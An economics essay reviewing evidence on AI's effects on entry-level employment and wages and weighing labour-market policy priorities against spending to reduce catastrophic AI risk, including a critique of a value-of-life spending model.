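The best reason to think that AI is responsible comes from how people use it. Anthropic classifies conversations with Claude by whether people hand a task over or work through it with the model. In occupations where handing over was one standard deviation more common (a typical difference between occupations), employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew about 10 percentage points less. Working through tasks with Claude had no such link, and among people in their forties this kind of use went with slightly higher employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI easily replaces codified knowledge, which people learn from textbooks,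 but not the tacit knowledge that comes with experience.

### Interest rates, the pandemic and education

Much else changed around the time of ChatGPT's release. The Federal Reserve had begun raising interest rates in March 2022, and technology firms were cutting back after a pandemic hiring boom. Remote work may also have made beginners harder to train. To test such explanations, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations that are similar on the factor being tested. The table shows how much less employment grew for workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth.

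| Adjustment for differences in | Gap in employment growth |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 points |
| Remote work | 15.2 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 points |
| All three | 8.0 points |

Interest rates make almost no difference in this test. But its measure of sensitivity to rates mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss how higher rates affected software firms. The timing is more convincing evidence that rates are not the cause, since the gap kept widening after rates had peaked and begun to fall.

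Over-hiring by technology firms explains little either. Leaving out computer occupations hardly changes the result, and leaving out technology firms shrinks the gap only slightly. A slower decline that began before ChatGPT is harder to rule out. Between 2018–19 and mid-2020, young people's employment in the most exposed jobs rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed. It has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall undid the pandemic boom and were complete by November 2022. A correction to the boom would not explain the further fall of about 17 points, but a longer-running decline might.

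Education is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. Adjusting for the share of graduates halves the gap, and with all three adjustments the estimate is too imprecise to exclude zero. If young graduates are struggling for some other reason, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic, perhaps half of the gap has nothing to do with AI. But if AI replaces what universities teach, the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. The gap also appears in occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have a degree, so education is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

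The gap may also be smaller among firms that don't use ADP, whose clients tend to be large. Between 2022 and 2024, the payroll data show a difference of 13.2 points between the most and least exposed fifths. The American Community Survey, a large government survey, shows a difference of 2.2 points, which is within the margin of error. The two sources give similar results for professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points, and differ mainly on education, health and public administration. The fall in beginners' office jobs is therefore probably real, but the 19% figure can't be assumed to hold for the whole country.

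### Firms that use AI and firms that don't

If AI were behind the fall in beginners' jobs, the firms that use it most should have cut those jobs most. This can be checked in Denmark, where Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, linked a survey of workers to official monthly records of jobs, hours and pay. In late 2024, they asked 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces about their use of chatbots and their employers' policies. The survey covered 11 highly exposed occupations, including software developers, accountants and customer support staff.

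Early-career employment in AI-exposed occupations fell in Denmark too, but workplaces that encouraged chatbot use reduced it no more than workplaces that didn't. The estimates are precise enough to rule out even modest differences. The same was true of firms that also bought their own chatbots and trained people to use them.

Humlum and Vestergaard then compared chatbot users with non-users in the same occupation. Users whose employers encouraged chatbot use earned about 9% more, but they had already earned more before ChatGPT was released. After the release, the two groups' pay and hours moved together, and the study rules out average effects larger than 2%. Even people who said chatbots saved them more than an hour a day saw no difference in pay. Users changed occupation more often, usually for better-paid work, but too few moved to affect the average.

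This is the best evidence against blaming AI for the fall, but it has two weaknesses. The records end in December 2024, before AI agents could do much office work. Firms may also have stopped hiring beginners because they expected AI to do the work later, in which case firms without AI would have cut back too.

American evidence is less direct, because ADP removes the names of firms from its data. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could compare only states, and found the sharpest falls in employment where people use Claude most. Those states probably also have more technology firms.

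In *Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact*, Dodini and Smith compare job postings for different occupations within the same industry in Texas, so a slump in one industry can't account for their results. If AI could automate 10 percentage points more of one occupation's tasks than another's, postings for the first had fallen by an extra 5% by the end of 2023 and 8% by early 2025. Existing firms cut postings about as much as the market overall, so new companies with few staff are not responsible for the decline. Dodini and Smith estimate a 2.6% reduction in all online postings in Texas in 2025.

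More than half of that fall came in ChatGPT's first year, which is suspiciously early for an effect of AI. Even in May 2024, only 40% of Texas firms used AI. Either employers were acting on what they expected AI to do, or something else was reducing demand for the same jobs. According to Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research*, Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledged in February 2026 that wider economic conditions probably explain the declines before 2024.

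### Layoffs blamed on AI

Employers attributed 120,136 planned job cuts to AI between January and September 2026, or 21% of all the cuts counted by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. Some of this is what critics call AI-washing, in which a company blames AI for layoffs to look modern, rather than blaming weak sales and looking troubled.

The reported job losses are small, even at face value. People Matters' *Goldman Sachs links 208,000 job cuts to AI since 2023* gives the bank's count up to October 2026, which is little more than 0.1% of the American workforce over three and a half years. It also cites an OECD survey in which 11% of employers that had adopted AI had cut staff over the previous year, and only a fraction of those named AI as a major reason. AI adopters were over three times as likely to have added staff, though growing firms may be more willing to buy AI.

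Payroll and vacancy studies avoid the problem of AI-washing because they don't rely on employers' explanations. They also capture jobs that firms never filled, which layoff counts leave out.

### Graduates' prospects and experienced workers' pay

Two studies from September 2026 seem to disagree about AI's effect on recent graduates. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that among new graduates in the subjects most exposed to AI, initial employment fell by five percentage points and earnings fell by 13%, partly because graduates moved into lower-paying sectors. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, compared with either older graduates or young people without degrees. When they also counted people who wanted a job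 but were not looking for one, the rate was nearly two points higher but still had not risen significantly.

Both can be right, because Fairlie and Wu looked at recent graduates in general, and a few badly affected subjects would barely move that average. A computer science graduate who takes a job in a shop also counts as employed. Graduate unemployment is therefore a poor test of whether AI has closed off the careers they trained for.

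Experienced workers seem to be doing better. Davis's *AI is simultaneously aiding and replacing workers, wage data suggest* compares American industries since late 2022. In the tenth of industries most exposed to AI, employment fell by 1% while total employment rose by about 2.5%. Yet weekly pay in those industries grew by 8.5%, slightly faster than the national 7.5%. In computer systems design, employment fell by 5% and pay rose by 16.7%. If AI were simply replacing workers, both employment and pay should have fallen.

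To explain the difference, Davis compared the pay of experienced workers and beginners in 205 occupations. In the typical occupation, experienced workers earn 40% more. Where experience brings no extra pay, a one-standard-deviation increase in AI exposure was associated with wage growth 0.28 percentage points lower. Where experience pays unusually well, as it does for lawyers, the same increase was associated with wage growth about 0.2 points higher. This fits the idea that AI substitutes for book learning and complements experience.

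However, some of the rise in average pay may reflect the loss of junior jobs rather than raises. An office with one beginner on $60,000 and one veteran on $120,000 pays $90,000 on average. If the beginner leaves and is not replaced, the average rises to $120,000 even though nobody got a raise. Brynjolfsson and colleagues avoided this problem by following people who stayed at the same firm, and found that base pay had grown slightly more slowly for those in exposed jobs. But base pay excludes bonuses and shares, which matter most in those jobs.

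### Why measures of exposure disagree

Most of these studies depend on exposure scores, which Equitable Growth describes as conjecture because nobody can yet check them against what AI has done to each job. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated their analysis with five alternatives:

- a 2018 rating of how well an occupation's tasks suit machine learning
- an index that matches the abilities a job requires with what AI can do
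- a version of that index for language models
- a version of it for image generators
- a score drawn from what people ask Microsoft's Bing Copilot to do.

Young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by between 10% and 13% under all five measures of exposure. Eckhardt and Goldschlag looked at workers of all ages and found no widespread fall in exposed jobs. Their results were also similar across five measures.

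Measures of AI exposure can agree on average across hundreds of occupations and still score individual jobs differently. They differ little on the least exposed jobs, such as roofing, because a chatbot can do few of a roofer's tasks however one counts them. The choice of definition matters most for office jobs, which people usually think are most at risk. A graphic designer is highly exposed to image generators but less so to language models. An accountant scores high if the measure covers everything software might do with a set of accounts, and lower if it covers only what people now ask a chatbot to do.

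Many scores also come from asking a language model to rate each job, and the ratings differ between models. Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?* reports that Claude 4.5 rated accountants as highly exposed, while Gemini 2.5 ranked them much lower. The four models in the study were similarly split over advertising managers and chief executives.

Errors of this kind tend to hide real effects, because if a study puts some safe jobs in its exposed group and some threatened ones in its comparison group, the two groups will look more alike than they should. A finding of no difference is therefore weaker evidence than it appears, and a ranking of individual jobs by risk is even less reliable.

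### The labour market as a whole

The Budget Lab at Yale University has looked for signs of AI in the share of workers in each kind of job. If AI were automating work on a large scale, the share in jobs exposed to AI should be shrinking. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* reports that the shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure stayed very steady over the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. In October 2026 the lab again found no connection between AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

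Brynjolfsson and colleagues agree about total employment, which has grown by about 6% in their payroll data since November 2022. It has grown by 4% even in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, reached a similar view in July 2026, despite his chief executive's warnings. Lichtenberg reports that McCrory wrote that he and his colleagues "don’t see significant impact of AI on the U.S. labor market". Job openings roughly matched the number of unemployed people, and unemployment had not risen faster among workers whose tasks people often automate with Claude than among other workers. McCrory attributes this to AI's uneven abilities. Claude doesn't handle all the tasks of any occupation on the government's list, and people who know a field well get better results from it.

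His comparison of unemployment rates, however, leaves out graduates who have never had a job, because American statistics classify unemployed people by their last job. If firms are mainly declining to hire beginners, much of the damage will not appear in the figures for exposed occupations.

The labour economist Berger (2026), in *Thoughts on AI’s Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, also considers broad employment counts a poor gauge of AI's effect. He thinks the average effect so far is very small, and points out that software developers' share of American employment has risen over the past year. He believes that AI contributes to the higher unemployment of young graduates but can't explain all of it. The evidence from payrolls, vacancies and Denmark doesn't support much stronger claims than these.

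### How far the present predicts the next decade

Douglas Elmendorf, a former director of the Congressional Budget Office, says in the Harvard Gazette's *Why AI hasn’t triggered mass layoffs* that what has happened in the labour market so far has "very little predictive power" for the effects of AI in five, ten or fifteen years. He thinks significant job losses are very likely over the next couple of decades, but expects most of the people affected to find new work.

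Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) set out four scenarios for the next 30 years in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* but decline to say how likely each one is.

| Scenario | Extra TFP growth a year | Fall in number of workers | Who receives the extra income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared gains | 0.5 points | None | Everyone, in proportion to income |
| Rising inequality | 0.5 points | None | The richest fifth |
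| Job losses and new jobs | 0.5 points | 2% | The richest fifth |
| Lasting displacement | 1 point | 6% | Owners of capital in the richest fifth |

In the third scenario, about 3 million people are out of work because of AI at any given time. By comparison, competition from Chinese imports eliminated an estimated total of 1.5 to 2 million US jobs between 2000 and 2007. In the fourth scenario, the economy is 35% larger after three decades than it would have been without AI, but people who keep their jobs earn no more.

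Even then, unemployment rises by only two percentage points. Labour force participation falls by four points, much as the economists in Karger and colleagues' survey expected if AI advances rapidly. The speed of the change matters as much as its scale. If demand for a skill declines over 20 years, many of the people who have it will retire and few newcomers will learn it, whereas a sudden drop forces people out of work in mid-career.

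Elmendorf is right that the absence of large job losses in today's figures is weak evidence about the 2030s. Most of the data reflect how firms used the AI available from 2023 to 2025, and many used it badly. Joseph Fuller of Harvard Business School estimates that AI could automate or assist with 41% of all work tasks, but that only about a third of firms' experiments with it succeed. He expects adoption to rise as cheaper, more specialised agents arrive. In Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios, wages also rise for years before they collapse. Bad news calls for the same caution, since a 19% shortfall among the youngest workers doesn't mean that older workers will be next.

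Current data test forecasts with near dates much better than those with later ones. McCrory does not expect AI to noticeably raise unemployment by July 2027, and a year's figures will provide much of the evidence needed to check that. Amodei's range extends to May 2030, but job losses would have to increase enormously, and well before that date, for his forecast to hold.

### What would separate the views

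The current evidence fits three accounts of the fall in young people's jobs, which make different predictions.

| What to watch | Mostly other causes | AI replaces beginners | AI replaces workers generally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring of beginners in exposed jobs | Recovers with the wider job market | Stays low | Stays low |
| Firms that use AI heavily, against similar firms that don't | No difference | Hire fewer beginners | Employ fewer people of all ages |
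| Experienced workers in exposed jobs | No gap | Steady jobs, steady or rising pay | Falling employment and pay |
| Participation among people of working age | Little change | Dips among the young | Falls year after year |

Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't would be the most informative, because interest rates and disrupted schooling affect both. Repeating the Danish study with 2026 records would show whether its result still holds after the arrival of capable agents.

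The ages of the workers affected are easier to track, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues now update their main results every month. There is already a faint sign of a gap among workers aged 26 to 30. In firms with records back to 2021, their employment grew by 7.4 points less in the jobs most exposed to AI than in the least exposed. In the smaller set of firms with records back to 2018, the difference is 4.8 points and could be due to chance. Some of the gap should spread to older age groups simply because people who missed out on a first job get older, so a gap among workers in their forties would be much stronger evidence that AI can replace experience.

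A recession would make all these comparisons harder to interpret while it lasted, because firms would cut jobs for ordinary reasons and might automate at the same time. The recovery would be more informative, because if sales returned to normal and firms still didn't refill jobs exposed to AI, interest rates and weak demand would no longer be plausible explanations.

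## The case for putting labour-market risks first

Economists who put labour-market risks first worry mainly about the future, because AI has so far done little measurable damage to employment outside entry-level office work. They fear that AI will hold down wages for decades and shift power from workers to the owners of machines. They also believe companies and governments are already making the decisions that will determine whether this happens. Acemoglu, the best known of them, wrote in July 2026 that steering AI "must be a first priority", as Axios reported in *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026).

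### Acemoglu's critique of the safety debate

Acemoglu set out his objection to the safety debate in August 2024, in an essay for Project Syndicate that the Oman Observer reprinted as *The AI safety debate is all wrong* (2024). He agrees that companies should make AI as safe as possible, like cars or medicines. What he objects to is the attention given to alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims of their designers and users, and to the fear that a misaligned superintelligence will destroy humanity. His argument runs as follows:

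1. Talk of an AI system's values treats the system as a person. If AI had a personality, the remedy would be to give it a good one, which is how he sees the written "constitutions" that Anthropic gives its models. He says the premise is false.
2. Whether a technology does good or harm depends on who controls it, what they want and what rules they face. No amount of research on car safety would have stopped the driver who used a car as a weapon at a white supremacist rally in Charlottesville, Virginia, in 2017.
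3. Even if AGI is coming, which he thinks highly unlikely, people will control very capable AI before it arrives. A year before AGI, some "Corporation X" will own a system that is almost as powerful, and could use it to destroy democracy.
4. Corporation X could do this without meaning to. It would go on enriching its shareholders even if the resulting inequality were more than a democracy could bear. A rival company would not restrain it, because competition could make both more ruthless.
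5. Solving alignment would therefore not make people safe. They would still need institutions strong enough to rein in technology companies and hold governments to account.

Acemoglu attributes the focus on superintelligence partly to hype. Talk of superintelligence makes AGI seem closer, which helps companies attract staff and investors.

The Corporation X example is the best part of the argument. An aligned AI does what its owner wants, so progress on alignment could make a malicious owner more dangerous. But the example assumes that the company controls its system. Acemoglu makes this true by definition, because he moves the date of AGI forward to whenever AI starts to act for itself. In practice, AI is likely to become autonomous gradually, and a company that could not reliably direct its system would be dangerous whatever its aims. The example also shows only that misuse could come before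 a loss of control, not which would be worse.

The point about hype is weaker. AI companies may profit from talk of superintelligence, but they also profit when employers believe that AI will soon replace their staff, so the same suspicion would count against warnings of mass job losses.

### Whether one worry excludes the other

The blogger Scott Alexander had already answered a simpler version of this argument in *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?*, published on Astral Codex Ten. He was replying to an earlier Washington Post article, in which Acemoglu told readers to worry about what AI does now and "stop worrying about evil super-intelligence". Alexander objects that harm today is no evidence against greater harm later. Climate change, for example, already contributes to wildfires, but nobody concludes from this that it can't cause famine by 2100.

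He adds that work on the two problems can overlap. For example, methods that explain how an algorithm makes parole decisions might also reveal whether an advanced system is hiding its goals. He also thinks superintelligence is a different kind of problem. People have always misused tools, such as by using electricity to power surveillance cameras, but no earlier tool had aims of its own.

Alexander also questioned the evidence of present harm. Acemoglu had cited a study he co-wrote, which found that workplaces exposed to AI hired fewer people for jobs unrelated to AI. The same study found no discernible effect on employment or wages across whole occupations or industries.

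Corporation X is a partial answer to Alexander, because it gives a reason to worry about human control even if superintelligence is coming. It is not a reason to ignore misalignment, and Acemoglu has not done so. In October 2025 he signed a call for a ban on developing superintelligence, according to Business Today's *'Father of AI' Geoffrey Hinton joins global plea to ban Superintelligent AI* (2025). The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that development could proceed safely and the public strongly supported it, according to Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026). For someone who regards AGI as a plan to replace workers, such a ban would protect workers as well as guard against misalignment. The remaining dispute is mostly about how much attention each risk should get, and researchers have run experiments on whether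 concern about one crowds out concern about the other.

### Why firms may automate too much

*Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) gives several reasons why automating a job can save a firm money without benefiting society, contrary to what economists often assume. One reason concerns workers who earn more than they could elsewhere, perhaps because they have a union or because a profitable product depends on their knowledge.

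Suppose such a worker costs $30 an hour but would produce and earn only $20 in another job, and a machine can do the work for $25. The firm saves $5 an hour by automating. But the economy uses $25 of resources to free a worker who produces $20 elsewhere, so it ends up $5 an hour poorer. The worker loses $10 an hour. Acemoglu and Restrepo have found evidence that firms aim automation at well-paid tasks of this kind.

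The American tax code adds to the problem by taxing firms much more heavily for hiring people than for buying software to replace them. Developers also have reasons to favour automation. Start-ups build what large companies will buy, and many AI researchers see AGI as the highest goal of their field. But Acemoglu and colleagues admit that there is no authoritative estimate of how much AI investment goes into replacing workers, and they rely on anecdotes to argue that it is too much.

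AI can also weaken workers without replacing them. Teleperformance, a call-centre company, has monitored employees in Colombia using cameras in their homes and software that alerts managers when someone eats at their desk or looks at a phone. Managers who can enforce obedience this way have less need to encourage it with good pay.

Automation does workers the most harm for the least benefit when the machine is barely cheaper than the person. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this "so-so" automation. For example, an insurer that spends $5 million a year on 100 clerks might replace them all with software. If the software costs $4.8 million a year, the insurer saves only $2,000 for each lost job. If it costs $500,000, the insurer saves $45,000 per job, and its customers and owners can spend that money on other things, which creates work elsewhere.

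This is how Acemoglu can expect little from AI and still fear for workers. However, his forecast also implies that the harm will be limited, because if AI takes over only about 5% of tasks in a decade, it can't put most people out of work in that time. He told Cowen in July 2026 that he would now raise his estimates only a little (*Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite*, Conversations with Tyler, 2026).

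### Steering AI towards workers

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson want companies to build more "pro-worker" AI, which they define as AI that makes human skills more valuable by expanding what workers can do. They illustrate the idea with three imaginary tools for aircraft mechanics:

- The Automator gives such detailed instructions that "any kid with a screwdriver" can maintain a plane. Airlines no longer need trained mechanics, so pay falls.
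- The Assistant helps trained mechanics to diagnose rare faults and learn faster. It makes their skills more useful, but it also lets beginners compete with veterans.
- Liftoff trains aircraft mechanics to maintain spacecraft, which almost nobody does yet, so it creates skilled work without taking any away.

Only Liftoff is unambiguously pro-worker. Even a tool that just helps people work faster is not, because it may make their work so cheap that their pay falls.

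Brynjolfsson also wants AI that complements people, although he expects far larger productivity gains than Acemoglu does. Acemoglu says that the two agree on many things and that he is pleased by Brynjolfsson's growing support for redirecting AI (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same crisis*).

The practical case for building AI that complements workers is that it can make mistakes and still help an expert, whereas it would have to be nearly perfect to work alone. A stethoscope similarly improves a doctor's diagnosis without making it infallible. Nursing, teaching and building all require judgement, so Acemoglu and colleagues expect AI to be more useful for assisting workers in these jobs than for replacing them. This argument gets weaker as AI becomes more reliable, and they acknowledge that they can't rule out AGI.

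Some tools of this kind already exist. In 2024 a Chinese delivery platform gave couriers with hearing impairments a chatbot that converts between text and speech, so that they could phone customers. These couriers' ratings caught up with those of their colleagues, whom they then outperformed. The tool let them make full use of the experience they had, though it didn't create a new kind of expertise.

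There is also some evidence that employers and governments can influence what a technology does to jobs. Acemoglu told Cowen that Japanese and South Korean carmakers, and to some extent German ones, redesigned jobs to create new tasks when they brought in robots, while American carmakers did not. In 2009 the American government began to pay hospitals to adopt electronic health records and to penalise those that did not. The share of hospitals with such records rose from about 10% to nearly 100% in less than a decade. Public insurance pays for 43% of American health care, so the government could use the same leverage to favour AI that helps nurses. But the health-records example shows only that public money can speed up adoption, and it is harder to choose the tools that will help workers.

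The economist Joshua Gans doubts that pro-worker AI is a coherent idea. Expertise earns high pay because it is scarce, so a tool that gives it to more people also makes it less valuable. Schools do the same, and nobody considers universal literacy bad for workers. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson recognise this tension and classify tools that spread expertise as ambiguous, but that leaves very few technologies that meet their standard for being pro-worker.

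Gans also sees no clear link between the failures they describe and their nine proposed policies, which include stricter antitrust enforcement, looser occupational licensing and legal protection for people whose work trains AI. He has a point about much of the list, but not the tax proposal. Equal taxes on hiring and on software would remove a known bias without anyone having to judge which tools are good for workers.

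Making that judgement in advance may be impossible. Acemoglu and colleagues praise an AI assistant that guides cleaners with disabilities through their work, and criticise the app Amazon uses to monitor and dismiss its delivery drivers. They guess that the two use much the same technology. The economics writer Noah Smith argues in Noahpinion's *We must do something. This is something. Therefore, we must do this* that inventors can't know how businesses will use what they make.

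Cowen asked Acemoglu whether a regulator would have to approve each company's use of AI. Acemoglu replied that he had never wanted that. He said change has to start with the aspirations of technology companies, with public policy in a supporting role. This approach does not need an all-knowing regulator, but it relies on persuading companies whose incentives, by his own account, favour automation.

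### Whether workers will recover as before

Defenders of automation reply that job losses are a normal consequence of progress and that workers have always recovered. Cowen told Acemoglu that automation links mass production to shared prosperity. He said that American wages are very high and that the labour share of income has fallen only from 62% to 60% once one counts the stock that companies give employees.

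Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that the labour share fell by six percentage points across the whole economy between 1981 and 2016, and by 28 points in manufacturing, from 74% to 46%. They accept that automation doesn't have to lower the labour share over the long run. The American share rose during the first eight decades of the twentieth century, and the share is higher in rich countries than in poor ones. They attribute this mainly to new tasks, which have appeared faster in some periods than in others.

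A recovery can also come too late for the workers who need it, or benefit other people instead. British weavers' earnings fell by two-thirds in the early nineteenth century, and wages recovered only later, when railways, new industries and offices needed skilled staff. Between 1940 and 1980, new kinds of work appeared in American factories and offices as automation removed old ones. After 1980, most of the new work was in professional, technical and managerial jobs, which many displaced workers were not qualified to do. Acemoglu told the political scientist Yascha Mounk that the real wages of men with only a high-school education fell almost every year from 1980 to 2014.

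The historical record is therefore good evidence that technologies like those of the past won't cause permanent mass unemployment, but that is little comfort to a displaced worker of 50. The record would also be a poor guide to the effects of AI that could learn the new tasks as quickly as people do.

### Jobs and democracy

In *What Happened to Liberal Democracy?*, Acemoglu (2026) turns from wages to politics. He told Mounk that a dictator can stay in power by paying soldiers and courtiers, but a liberal democracy needs broad public support to survive, and that this support depends on economic growth that benefits every social group.

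In the decades after the Second World War, a company that wanted to make more cars or fridges had to hire more people, and unions and labour laws helped ensure it paid them well. Acemoglu says he knows of no society that has sustained shared prosperity in any other way. Automation breaks the link between growth and hiring, because a company can expand while laying people off.

He told Lichtenberg that if 30% or 40% of new graduates couldn't find work, the historical precedent would be revolution, though he added that revolutions are hard to predict. In August 2026 he said that liberal democracy could not survive if 50%, 60% or 70% of people were jobless and without hope or dignity. His own forecast of AI's effects comes nowhere near these figures, so he is warning about a future he considers unlikely.

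History partly supports the argument. German democracy collapsed amid the mass unemployment of the early 1930s, but American democracy survived the Great Depression, when about a quarter of workers had no job. Acemoglu admires the coalition of manual workers, educated progressives and southern conservatives that Franklin Roosevelt held together in those years. Joblessness on that scale is dangerous, but the outcome depends heavily on how governments respond.

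The best reason to treat labour-market risk as more than a problem for the welfare system is political. Governments can usually compensate people after they lose their jobs, but governments may no longer want to once voters have lost their political power. Workers whom no company needs can't threaten to strike, and a company that had replaced its staff would have one less reason to care what people thought.

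### When wages no longer support people

Korinek makes the opposite assumption about the technology. If machines become able to do everything people can, better-designed tools won't protect wages for long. Economists sometimes reply that people will always have a comparative advantage in something, meaning the work where their disadvantage relative to machines is smallest. Korinek points out that horses still have a comparative advantage too, but the combustion engine destroyed most of their economic value.

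He expects some demand for human work to last, because many people will prefer a human therapist or football team. Doctors and lawyers may keep their jobs for a time as a "human veneer", passing on an AI's advice. But he thinks most of these jobs will disappear as laws change and people come to trust machines.

His solution is to share the output instead of protecting the jobs. If AGI made the economy grow very fast, a "small sliver" of the extra output could compensate everyone whose wages fell, leaving nobody worse off. The share needed depends on growth. Suppose workers earn $60 of every $100 the economy produces, and their total pay then falls to $20. Making up the lost $40 takes 20% of output if output has doubled, but only 4% if it has risen tenfold. Output rises tenfold in about 14 years at the 18% annual growth of Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios, while at 3.5% it takes 20 years just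 to double. With so-so automation there might be hardly any extra output to share, which is one reason Acemoglu puts more weight on changing the technology.

In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) argue that once AI can do all essential work, almost all income will go to the owners of physical capital such as computing hardware and robots. They favour two ways of sharing it. One is a universal basic income, funded by a tax on capital, that rises with capital income. The other is universal basic capital, which gives people a stake in the capital itself. Ownership is now very unequal. On the Gini scale, where 0 means that everybody has the same and 1 that one person has everything, American incomes before redistribution score 0.42 and holdings of publicly traded shares more than 0.9.

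The proposals face two main difficulties. If foreigners own a country's AI and data centres, the country may be unable to capture much of the income. The proposals also assume that AI remains under human control. Growiec and colleagues limit their conclusion to AI that is aligned with people, and in their model, citizens would lose any income that an autonomous AI kept for itself, just as they would lose income that went abroad. In the future Korinek describes, sharing the gains from AI therefore depends on keeping AI under human control, a problem that Acemoglu wants people to stop dwelling on.

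Wage insurance and retraining suit a milder future, in which people who lose their jobs can find others, but they aren't much use to people who can't. If someone who earned $60,000 has to take a job at $45,000, insurance that covered half the difference would pay $7,500 a year for a limited time. Wage insurance costs far less than a basic income and doesn't require anyone to predict which tools will help workers.

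### What kind of priority follows

Labour-market risks could deserve priority if they are larger than the risk of catastrophe, more certain, easier to reduce or nearer. The case that they are larger is weak. Even the loss of tens of millions of jobs would be a smaller harm than extinction, and only the collapse of democracy would be nearly as hard to reverse. Acemoglu does not estimate how likely that collapse is.

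A better argument for putting labour-market risks first is that moderate losses are more certain than extinction. Economists have measured the effects of earlier automation on wages, and most expect AI to displace some workers, whereas estimates of the chance of extinction rest largely on judgement. This supports permanent programmes such as wage insurance, which cost little when few people claim. The argument doesn't extend to mass joblessness, which economists doubt even rapid progress in AI would cause by 2050.

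Whether labour risks are easier to reduce depends on the policy. Governments already know how to pay unemployment benefits and change taxes, but nobody has yet shown that a government can steer AI towards creating new tasks. If priority goes to whatever reduces the most harm per dollar, the case for tax reform and insurance is much stronger than the case for trying to redirect the whole industry.

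The argument best supports the view that labour risks are nearer. Beginners in some occupations may already be losing out, and people can misuse powerful AI before it escapes anyone's control. But a nearer danger should come first only if work on the later one can wait. A town should repair a leaking school roof this month, but if it also needs a flood wall that takes ten years to build, it should start on that now too. A government could also expand either wage insurance or alignment research without cutting the other, because wage insurance needs tax revenue and administrators, while alignment research needs specialised researchers and access to advanced models.

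## The case for heavy spending against catastrophic risk

Economists who favour heavy spending against an AI catastrophe mostly use the method governments use to decide whether a road needs a crash barrier. They multiply the chance of death by the value of the lives at stake and compare the result with the cost. An AI catastrophe could kill everyone, so even a small probability justifies a large sum. The calculation strongly supports spending far more than the world does now. Whether it justifies spending several per cent of GDP depends on how large the risk is and how much spending could reduce it, and there is little good evidence on either.

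### The value-of-life calculation

Economists derive the $10 million value of a statistical life from small risks. If workers want an extra $1,000 a year to take a job that adds a 1-in-10,000 chance of death each year, 10,000 of them together receive $10 million for one expected death.

Jones applies the same rate to AI. Avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth 1% of $10 million, or $100,000 a person, which is more than a year's GDP per head (about $85,000). People can pay this in instalments, and it protects all the years they have left, perhaps 40 for the average American. Spread over two decades, it comes to $5,000 a year, a little over 5% of GDP, and over one decade to about 12%.

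Jones's calculation relies only on the self-interest of people alive today. It puts no value on future generations, unlike the arguments of philosophers such as Toby Ord and William MacAskill, who stress the trillions of people who might never be born.

For the whole country, a 1% risk of extinction amounts to an expected loss of about $34 trillion. A $1 billion safety programme would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by one in 3.4 million. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, cite estimates that the world spent only around $50 million on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020, and that about 400 people worked on alignment in 2022. Both figures are old, but even if spending had grown a hundredfold since 2020, it would still be less than 0.02% of American GDP.

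### How well the money works

The figure of 5% assumes that the money would remove the whole risk. Jones drops this assumption in a model where the risk depends on spending:

δ(x) = δ₀ × [(1 − φ) + φ × e^(−αx)]

Here x is spending, δ₀ is the risk without any spending, φ is the largest share of that risk that spending could remove, and α is how quickly spending removes that share. In Jones's main case, the risk is 1% over ten years, spending can remove at most half of it, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. This would lower the risk from 1% to 0.75%, and spending a second year's GDP would lower it to 0.625%.

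The table gives the best level of spending according to the model, first in the main case and then with one assumption changed at a time.

| Assumption changed | Best spending, as a share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| The initial risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
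| Future people, as many as are alive now, also count | 29.5% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn from wide ranges, including an initial risk anywhere from zero to 2%. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations, which is why he says that spending 1% is justified in most cases. In a third of the simulations the best amount was zero, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it.

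These results look too high, however. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person. In the model, this lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth only $33,000 per person at $10 million a life. The cause seems to be mismatched units in the March 2025 version of the paper. The model measures income and spending over ten-year periods, but it values a life at 180 times the consumption of one period, whereas $10 million is 180 times the consumption of one year.

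When the units match, the best amount to spend in the main case is zero, and spending is worthwhile only if the initial risk exceeds about 2.4%. The best amount is 8.3% of GDP for a risk of 5% and 15.8% for a risk of 10%. The simulations have the same unit mismatch, so the finding that spending at least 1% of GDP is justified in most cases is probably too strong for risks of 2% or less.

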